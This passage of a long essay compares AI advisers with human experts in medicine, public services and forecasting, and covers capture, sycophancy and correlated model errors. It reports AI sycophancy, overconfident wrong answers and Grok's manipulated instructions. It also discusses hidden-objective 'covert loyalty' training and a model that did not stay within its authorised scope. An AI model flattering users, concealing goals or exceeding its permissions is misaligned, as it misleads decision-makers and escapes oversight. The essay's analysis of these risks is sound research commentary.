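In medicine, researchers can give a doctor and an AI system the same case and compare both answers with the final diagnosis. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes one such study, published in *Science*. Researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients as they stood at three points from arrival to admission, and compared its diagnoses with those of two experienced physicians who had the same information. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs began to get worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model correctly suggested that a history of lupus might explain the symptoms.

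The study covered 76 patients, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. On arrival, when the least information was available, the model was right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 50% to 55%. These figures count nearly correct diagnoses as right, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). With more information, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%. The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients on arrival and about two later. The lead was largest when a quick second opinion might be most useful, but the later difference of two patients is weak evidence that the model is better.

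The model also scored 89% on written treatment plans, compared with 34% for doctors. These scores are not the proportion of patients who recovered. The model worked from text alone, while a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. None of those involved thought the findings justified replacing doctors. The model they tested, o1, was already well behind the newest ones.

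Microsoft reported a much larger gap in October 2026, also in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a single model play five doctors with different jobs. One proposes diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising and bleeding gums. An ordinary model, GPT-5, focused on nerve disorders and never identified the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

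MAI-DxO was right in about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, calls it more than twice as accurate. But the doctors were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the study took place in a controlled simulation. Journals tend to publish cases because they are puzzling, and the patients nearly always have a disease. The test therefore shows little about how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests or suspect a rare disease in someone who is only tired.

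The gap is much smaller in some other studies. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* tested older ChatGPT models on emergency cases. The models were 97% to 99% accurate, compared with 92% for doctors, but the paper found no clear evidence that the models were better at diagnosis.

| Cases | Doctors correct | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult published cases | about 36% | about 83% |
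| 76 emergency patients, on arrival | 50–55% | 67% |
| The same patients, with more information | 70–79% | 82% |
| Emergency cases given to older ChatGPT models | 92% | 97–99% |

The studies used different models, doctors and scoring methods, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the AI system's lead is largest on the cases doctors find hardest, and there is little room for improvement where doctors already get nine in ten right. On clinical questions about breast cancer, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* found no significant difference between any of the models it tested and any group of doctors. The models' average scores ranged from 2.35 to 3, and senior doctors averaged 2.81. As with ForecastBench, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two sides were equal.

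There is more evidence about how doctors perform with real patients than about how AI systems do, but not all of it favours doctors. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that doctors miss about one in nine of the most dangerous conditions. The two *Science* studies suggest that an AI system could catch some of those, but they don't show whether patients would be better off, which depends on what mistakes the system makes as well as how many. Microsoft plans to have real patients use its system at an American medical centre.

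### Public services and war games

People also ask chatbots everyday questions about benefits, taxes and official documents. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested several models with more than 22,000 prompts such as "How do I apply for universal credit?" and compared their answers with official government information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct but quality varied considerably, especially on specialised or less common queries. The models rarely indicated that they did not know something, and attempted every question, even those they got wrong.

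Some of these mistakes could cost people money. Llama 3.1 8B stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could lead someone to pay for an unnecessary legal case. Another model gave wrong information about who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, so someone who relied on that answer might never apply.

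This is good evidence that chatbots make mistakes about public services, but Computer Weekly describes no comparison with human advisers. To find out whether AI advice is worse than human advice, researchers would have to put the same questions to government helplines and advice charities, then check the answers against the same official sources. They would also have to decide how to count callers who give up while on hold. A human adviser who says "I'm not sure, let me check" may be much safer than a confident chatbot, but without such a test nobody knows how often human advisers do this. The Open Data Institute tested mostly small or older models, but it found that small models often did about as well as large ones on these questions, so using a larger model may not solve the problem.

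War games, in which people play out an imaginary crisis, cannot show whether AI advisers or human experts are wrong less often, because there is no real outcome to compare their choices with. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University gave national-security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions. An experiment like this can show that a model is more willing to use force than experienced officials are. But if the model recommends a blockade and the experts recommend talks, calling the model mistaken assumes that the experts are right. Human experts have no accuracy record here either, since real crises between nuclear powers are rare.

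### Where there is little evidence

Entrants in a forecasting contest receive finished questions and reply with probabilities. Advisers must also work out which questions matter and explain what would make an outcome more or less likely. In trials at Good Judgment, AI systems that tried to write forecasting questions on complex topics wrongly assumed that certain data existed and missed political context. However, *Telling the Future* argues that AI could be especially useful for explaining forecasts and exploring alternatives, because having a group of people do this is often too slow and expensive. Neither source offers a controlled comparison.

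The minister mainly needs *conditional forecasts*, which are predictions of what will happen if she chooses a particular policy. She wants to know how many people will need hospital care if she closes the schools and how many if she leaves them open. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Some seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but in late 2026 they still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

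Human advisers answer conditional questions every day, but their record is also hard to assess. If the minister closes the schools, she can compare the forecast for closure with what happens, but she can never check the forecast for leaving them open. Top superforecasters may have an advantage on conditional questions, but that does not show that an ordinary scientific panel has one.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the minister. Suppose that ministers usually close schools when an outbreak is already severe. Hospital admissions will then tend to be high after closures, so a forecaster could correctly expect more admissions if the schools close, even though closing them reduces admissions. The minister needs to know how many admissions closure itself would prevent in this outbreak, which is a *causal question*. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems might approach this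 by forecasting for many combinations of circumstances, such as whether the virus has reached the suburbs and whether people are already staying at home. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise. Failure in this simple artificial world would be a bad sign for an AI system, but success would not show that it could forecast the effects of decisions in a real outbreak. For some real policies, human experts already have randomised trials, which are better evidence than any forecasting contest could offer. These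 trials support the tested treatment or policy rather than the experts' personal judgement, and an AI adviser can read them too.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but those with known answers are mostly short-range. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement is still better over periods of years, although AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Few long-range forecasts by human experts have been scored, mainly the 25-year forecasts studied by Tetlock and colleagues, but AI systems have no comparable record. Researchers can't test today's models by asking them to forecast the year 2000 from the perspective of 1975, because the models were trained on text about what happened. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern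 events from an AI system before asking it to forecast them.

According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts are not very concerned, because things with a 5% chance do happen and the misses may all come from one mistake about the speed of progress. Others suspect that the usual method is at fault. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and make small adjustments, which works badly if AI systems keep gaining abilities that no earlier system had.

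Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the institute said that it then raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what rapid progress would imply. Human specialists have a slightly better record on this subject, since they underestimated AI less badly than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would like to ask AI forecasters which strategies are most likely to reduce existential risk. He wonders whether the error behind these missed forecasts would also affect their answers.

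## Whose interests bend the advice?

Forecasting contests reward accuracy, but most advisers work for someone who also cares about the decision. An expert who knows the right answer may still slant it to suit an employer, an industry or the minister. *Capture* means that an adviser's or regulator's judgement is biased towards a party with a stake in the outcome.

### Capture, sponsorship and careers

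The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese explain his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A rule that keeps new haulage firms off the roads is worth a lot to the existing firms, so they lobby and donate to get it. Each customer loses only a little, and so has hardly any reason to find out about the rule.

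Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states in the 1930s set stricter limits on lorries where railway routes were short, because lorries compete most with trains on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with looser limits may have had smaller populations, so that freight travelled further and heavy lorries endangered fewer people. The United States also deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article, which is hard to explain if industries get the rules that protect them.

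Later work treats capture as a matter of degree. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews several routes to it, including pressure, lobbying by supplying information, and the revolving door between regulators and the firms they oversee. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they also complain that most people who allege capture don't seriously try to establish the cause.

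Capture need not involve money. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, holds that in established democracies, regulators' gradual adoption of the views of the people they regulate is usually a greater threat than bribery. An epidemiologist who has worked with hospital managers for twenty years may sincerely come to see an outbreak as they do, without having received any payment she could declare.

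Industry funding of medical research is easier to study because most published trials name their sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these compared more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 in 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the results and low for the conclusions.

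The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which keeps the people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies have reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. A minister who checked only whether the methods looked sound would still miss the difference.

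Trials seem to favour the sponsor less often when even part of their funding is independent of industry. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding. Reviews of existing evidence are closer to what a scientific panel writes, but there are fewer figures for them. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that three of the four reviews funded by the artificial sweetener industry favoured sweeteners, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry funding, though four reviews are too few to tell how large the effect is.

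Career incentives are harder to measure. Officials may play down bad news to protect their jobs, as Shulman suspected, but An and colleagues doubted that economists miss recessions mainly because they fear for their reputations.

### What a gap in interests does to advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an adviser can convey when his interests differ from those of the person he advises. The resulting Crawford–Sobel model is the standard treatment of "cheap talk", meaning advice that costs nothing to give and that the decision-maker cannot verify. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) applies the model to a manager who wants to invest more than his shareholders do, and the same formulas work for the health minister.

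Suppose an outbreak will require between 0 and 1,000 hospital beds, with every number equally likely, and an expert from the hospitals' association knows the exact figure. The minister wants to prepare exactly that many. The expert wants 100 more, because the hospitals will keep them afterwards, and the minister knows this. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the number of beds prepared and the number they want.

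He cannot credibly tell her the exact number. If she believed him, he would add 100. She would learn to subtract 100, so he would add 200, and soon his figures would mean nothing. He can, however, credibly tell her whether the number is above or below 300. She then prepares the midpoint of the range, which is 150 beds or 650. If the true number is exactly 300, he would like her to prepare 400, which is 250 away from either option. He prefers 150 for any lower number and 650 for any higher one, so he gains nothing by lying.

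More generally, if the expert wants the minister to exceed the true number by a fraction *b* of the maximum, he can convey at most *N* different messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table shows the best she can do. Her typical error is the square root of her average squared error.

| Extra beds the expert wants | Different messages he can convey | Minister's typical error |
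|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 beds |
| 20 | 5 | 81 beds |
| 100 | 2 | 176 beds |
| 250 or more | 1, which tells her nothing | 289 beds |

The minister still prepares 500 beds on average, which is also the average need. The expert's preference for extra beds therefore doesn't raise the average number prepared, but it does prevent him from passing on much of what he knows.

She would do better to let him decide. He would order 100 beds too many every time, but that is a smaller error than 176. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that delegation makes more outcomes possible because the decision-maker can no longer second-guess what she hears. But delegation is only attractive if she knows the gap is small. If the expert secretly wanted 600 extra beds, letting him decide would produce more than twice the error of ignoring him.

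### What could bend an AI adviser

Goldhaber lists six doubts about AI advisers. Two are flattery and developers' biases. He also expects "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to be building truthful AI and their customers struggle to tell which ones are. His other doubts are that nobody may be able to validate the advice, that relying on it could start a slide towards disempowering human decision-makers, and that trustworthy advisers may take too much longer to build than merely clever ones.

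Of the influences on AI advice, researchers have most thoroughly measured *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people who had answered requests for personal advice. The models affirmed what users had done about 50% more often than the people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

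Flattery also changed what people believed. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues had people read or discuss a personal conflict with a model that either flattered them or did not. After live conversations about their own conflicts, the flattered participants rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more.

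These comparisons may exaggerate the difference between AI and human advisers. The human advice came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, and strangers have little reason to flatter anyone. A civil servant whose promotion depends on a minister has much more reason to flatter her. Nobody has shown that a chatbot would flatter the minister more than her own staff do.

For factual advice, the main danger is that a system drops a correct answer when the user objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7%, a model changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Such percentages depend heavily on how researchers define sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways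 of measuring it and objected that researchers do not test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

More recent tests show that newer models are sensitive to a user's choice of words. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models from more than twenty vendors on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Each decision had two reasonable options, and each option was tested as the user's favourite so that a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user had first written "I've settled on Luna", models were on average 24 percentage points more likely to agree that Luna was the better name. This happened in 105 of the 106 models. The test allowed only yes or no answers, so it measures models' lean towards the user but not how much harm that does.

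In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured only unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by about 7 points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different user, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. An AI adviser that has the minister's files and remembers her earlier questions may therefore be more useful to her but less likely to correct her.

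Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined a common explanation, that models become too agreeable because developers train them on human ratings, and raters may prefer to hear that they are right. In three sets of ratings, the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival only slightly more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. These gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but in one set the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. The researchers work at Meta, which develops such models, so readers should probably keep that conflict of interest in mind.

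Developers' interests are a separate source of bias. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that wants returning customers has a reason to leave some flattery in. It also has reasons to limit the flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. So far there is mostly argument, and little evidence, about whether developers tilt advice towards their own products or against regulation that would cost them money.

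An adviser with a commercial interest can still give some useful advice. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who only wants to make a sale. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe him on that point, and both benefit. Similarly, an AI system whose developer profits from every hospital contract could still give the minister sound advice on which of two hospitals to expand, but she should be more careful when she asks whether to expand either.

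At least one case of political interference is public. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed because the result was absurd, but a slight and consistent lean in the same direction would have been much harder to detect.

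Whoever controls a model's training could also give it a *covert loyalty*, a hidden tendency to serve that person or group. The model might give excellent advice on outbreaks for years and bias its answers only when a decision affected its developer's power. This is technically plausible, since researchers have trained models with hidden objectives to test whether auditors can find them. There is no public evidence that anyone has given a covert loyalty to an adviser in ordinary use. Corrupting a model might take only a few employees, whereas corrupting a scientific panel would require winning over several people, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

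A misaligned system can give biased advice without anyone intending it. Training may leave the system with goals that its developer never chose, and its advice could then favour those goals, perhaps by recommending decisions that give AI systems more access or less supervision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that a leading developer cannot always get the behaviour it intends. It does not show that misaligned goals have distorted the advice people get, and for now that remains a prediction.

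### Is it the same problem?

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the source of a gap in interests makes no difference. An expert who wants 100 extra beds for his hospitals can convey as much information as an AI system that prefers 100 extra because of its training. This supports the view that biased advice is an old problem and AI is a new source of it.

However, the minister in the example knows the direction and size of the expert's bias. With real human advisers, she often has a rough idea of both, because she can find out who employs them and has met people like them before. Cultural capture and undeclared payments show that this knowledge is incomplete. But with an AI adviser, she may not even know the direction of the bias, and if she takes the advice at face value, her decision will reflect the full bias.

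Human interests also conflict with one another. A teachers' union, the tourist industry and hospital doctors may all give the minister slanted advice about closing schools, but they slant it differently and have good reason to expose one another's exaggerations. Wolitzky shows that, in theory, a decision-maker can sometimes learn the whole truth from two biased advisers if she will do something they both dislike whenever their reports disagree. Real ministers can rarely make such a threat, but they can ask each side what is wrong with the other's figures.

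Consulting several AI systems may not produce the same contest, since nearly all of Parikh's models leaned towards the user. But the policy this favours depends on the minister, so one who wants to close schools and one who wants to leave them open could both feel confirmed by the same system.

Some people trust human advisers more because a catastrophe would harm them too. Almost no human expert would knowingly recommend a policy that led to extinction, whereas a badly misaligned AI might have no comparable reason to avoid doing so. But sharing the danger is a weaker safeguard against ordinary self-interest. An official who warns of a 1% risk will probably look foolish, so she may stay silent even though she would suffer along with everyone else if the disaster happened. Japan's nuclear regulators lived in the country they were supposed to protect, yet they received much of the blame for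 the Fukushima accident because of their alleged subservience to the industry.

An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it could report bad news that a junior official would bury. But if developers reward a system for pleasing users, the training may have much the same effect as a boss who promotes flatterers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one version of this on a small model. When an AI judge scored the model's answers for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement ended up about 3 points higher than when the judge's instructions played those qualities down.

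Developers can retrain a model far more quickly than anyone can reform a profession, but Parikh's results suggest that such retraining may have only a shallow effect. When a user writes "Luna is the better choice, right?", many newer models agree less than when asked a neutral question, while older ones often agree more. One recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more after "I've settled on it". Parikh cannot tell what caused the change, but it is what one would expect if developers had trained their models against a familiar phrasing and left the underlying tendency to agree with users in place.

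Stigler thought preaching to regulators was pointless as long as their political support depended on serving the industry. Similarly, retraining may do little to reduce sycophancy if developers still earn more from models that please their users.

### Who answers for bad advice?

A doctor who gives bad advice can lose her licence, and a civil servant can lose his job. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, argues that AI systems already know enough to replace human financial advisers but lack their fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* reports that he thinks this duty has "no teeth" without personal liability.

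People can sue the company that runs a chatbot, though not the chatbot itself. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The European Union has revised its product liability law to cover software, including AI systems, for products sold after 9 December 2026. That law compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who only lost money on bad advice. A ministry could write its own standards and penalties into a contract, but it would have to negotiate them with a company that may have few rivals. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University's law school, calls the question of who is responsible for AI financial advice "really unresolved".

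Accountability for human advisers also has large gaps. According to IBTimes UK, American financial advisers may or may not owe a fiduciary duty, depending on whether they are registered investment advisers, stockbrokers or insurance agents. A federal rule meant to cover advice on moving retirement savings collapsed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court. Patients may never learn that a doctor missed their illness. Economists don't need a licence, so they can't lose one for failing to predict a recession.

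Penalties work best against provable misconduct. They do little about the epidemiologist who sincerely shares the hospital managers' outlook, or about a panel whose forecast was reasonable but wrong. A slight bias in an AI system's advice would be similarly hard to prove in a lawsuit. But if the lawsuit succeeded, the developer could correct the advice for all its customers at once, whereas striking off a doctor prevents only that doctor's mistakes.

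## Do AI advisers fail together more than human experts do?

The minister could guard against one bad adviser by consulting several. This helps less if AI systems from three companies learned from the same articles, or if three epidemiologists trained together and read the same case reports. How much less depends on the *error correlation*, *r*, which is 0 when two advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

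### How many advisers is a group worth?

Suppose that *n* advisers each estimate how many hospital beds the outbreak will require, and the minister averages their estimates. Each adviser's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

because the *n* individual variances add up to *n*σ², the *n*(*n* − 1) pairings contribute *r*σ² each, and averaging divides the total by *n*². The average of *k* independent advisers would have a variance of σ² ÷ *k*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of advisers*, which is how many independent advisers the group is worth:

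*k* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As the group grows, *k* approaches 1 ÷ *r* but never exceeds it. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that such limits "tend to be remarkably low".

| Error correlation | 3 advisers are worth | 20 advisers are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5 |
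| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If each adviser is typically wrong by 200 beds, the average of twenty advisers with independent errors is typically wrong by 45. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically wrong by 98 beds. At a correlation of 0.77, it is typically wrong by 177, so the minister gains little by consulting the other nineteen.

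The formula assumes that all the advisers are equally accurate, but people and AI systems may differ in accuracy. A single AI adviser with a typical error of 90 beds would be more accurate than the twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. The correlation also doesn't measure bias, because adding the same error to every answer leaves *r* unchanged.

### Wrong answers that AI models share

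*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. One data set covered 71 models and 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from 349 models chose the same wrong answer in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

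Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because examiners try to write tempting wrong answers, and these will attract people as well as models. The study has no figure for human candidates, so we can't tell from it whether the models agreed more than people would have. The 60% agreement is also not a correlation of 0.6, so it can't be used in the formula above.

Buying models from different companies does little to reduce shared mistakes. On the first set of questions, two models from the same company shared only about 2 percentage points more of their mistakes than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with a model one standard deviation more accurate than average sharing about 5.5 points more of its mistakes with a typical other model. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that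 both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement and score 0.5. The researchers' full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

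Both studies may have exaggerated how much the models have in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Each model is right 70% of the time, and from that figure alone we would expect two unrelated models to match on 58% of questions. They will actually match on 66%, because both do well on the easy half. The simple version of the measure gives them a score of 0.19, even though their mistakes are unrelated among questions of equal difficulty.

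In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed answers from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Once they allowed for question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, but thought it explained little of the trend they found.

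However, the correction can hide real dependence. Jo and colleagues had to estimate how hard a question was from how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a set of hard questions. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' mistakes seemed almost unrelated, and the shared mistakes appeared only as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the models on the first leaderboard were independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence.

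If every model gets a question wrong, consulting another model won't help the minister, whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters for the comparison with human experts, because a question that is hard for every model may be just as hard for every epidemiologist. In that case, her panel would get it wrong too, and AI advice would not have added to the risk.

### Copies of one model

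Consulting the same model several times usually helps even less than consulting different models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model bet against one another on quiz questions with one true and one false answer. The correlation between two copies' mistakes was about 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent advisers. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%, and using forty copies did not help. Between different small models, the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten of them worth about 2.2 independent advisers.

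*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares copies of a model to one person who is asked the same question twice. Averaging that person's two answers helps less than asking two people, but it helps more if the person is asked to start from a different premise the second time. Begin and colleagues tried something similar by giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. This lowered the correlation between copies from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the answers less accurate.

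Part of the correlation seems to come from preference training, in which developers teach a model to favour the kinds of answer that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. These models are old, and the quiz was about popular misconceptions, which may have raised all the figures. But the comparison is persuasive because each pair of versions differed only in preference training.

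Studies of newer systems are scarcer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and another kind of AI system grade work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used each vendor's more advanced models, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other system's confident mistakes. However, the study treated human ratings as the correct answers, so if the human raters were wrong about an essay, two AI systems that graded it correctly would appear to share a mistake.

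### Are forecasting models really one oracle?

Forecasting is closer to the minister's problem than quizzes and essays are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far behind today's leading models, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had been settled between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result.

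Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". By the formula, they are worth 1.2 independent advisers. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the most that any number of models could be worth at this correlation. Spiro adds that error correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If so, pooling would improve human forecasts far more than AI forecasts.

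But Spiro's measure produces high correlations even between forecasters with nothing in common, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. If two people answer 50% to every question, both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly. The correlation is also high if their answers are unrelated. Suppose half of all events happen, and each person flips their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's error, and the coin adds 0.04. The correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than that of Spiro's models.

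Good forecasters share these errors too. If an election is a toss-up, the best available forecast is 50%, and everyone who gives it will have the same error once the result is known. A fair comparison would compute the correlations between individual human forecasters in the same way and on the same questions. Spiro compared the models with each other, but for humans had only the combined forecast of the Metaculus community. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from a citation of a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick.

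*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an earlier draft by the same researchers, points to a much higher figure for experts. It covers about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. The average forecast's error was 21% smaller than the average economist's. If the economists' errors had been independent, averaging 25 forecasts would have reduced the error by about 80%.

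The average forecast had 79% of an individual's typical error and therefore about 62% of the variance (0.79²). For a large panel, this ratio is close to the error correlation *r*, so *r* was about 0.6 for the economists. Averaging would have removed 45% of the error if the correlation had been 0.3, and 68% if it had been 0.1. Mannes and colleagues also studied laboratory participants who estimated things such as temperatures and distances. Averaging removed 37% of their error, which implies a correlation of about 0.4.

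These estimates are rough because they treat all the judges as equally accurate and compare numerical forecasts with yes-or-no questions. But like Spiro's figure, they include errors about things nobody could have predicted. Twenty economists whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 1.6 independent advisers, while twenty models at 0.77 are equivalent to 1.3. Models may still share more of their errors than experts do, but the evidence doesn't support Spiro's claim that their correlation is three to five times as high.

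### Why human experts err together

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available evidence plus random noise. For example, two epidemiologists might both look at hospital admissions and traces of the virus in sewage, two indicators with a correlation of 0.5. One gives admissions twice as much weight as sewage, and the other does the opposite. Without noise, their opinions would still have a correlation of 0.93. It would fall to 0.5 only if each ignored the other's preferred indicator.

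Noise makes experts less alike. If each epidemiologist's noise has a quarter of the variance of her underlying opinion, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.74. This noise makes individual experts unreliable, but it also makes it worth asking several of them. A consistent AI system has less noise to average out, so its errors can be more correlated even if it is more accurate.

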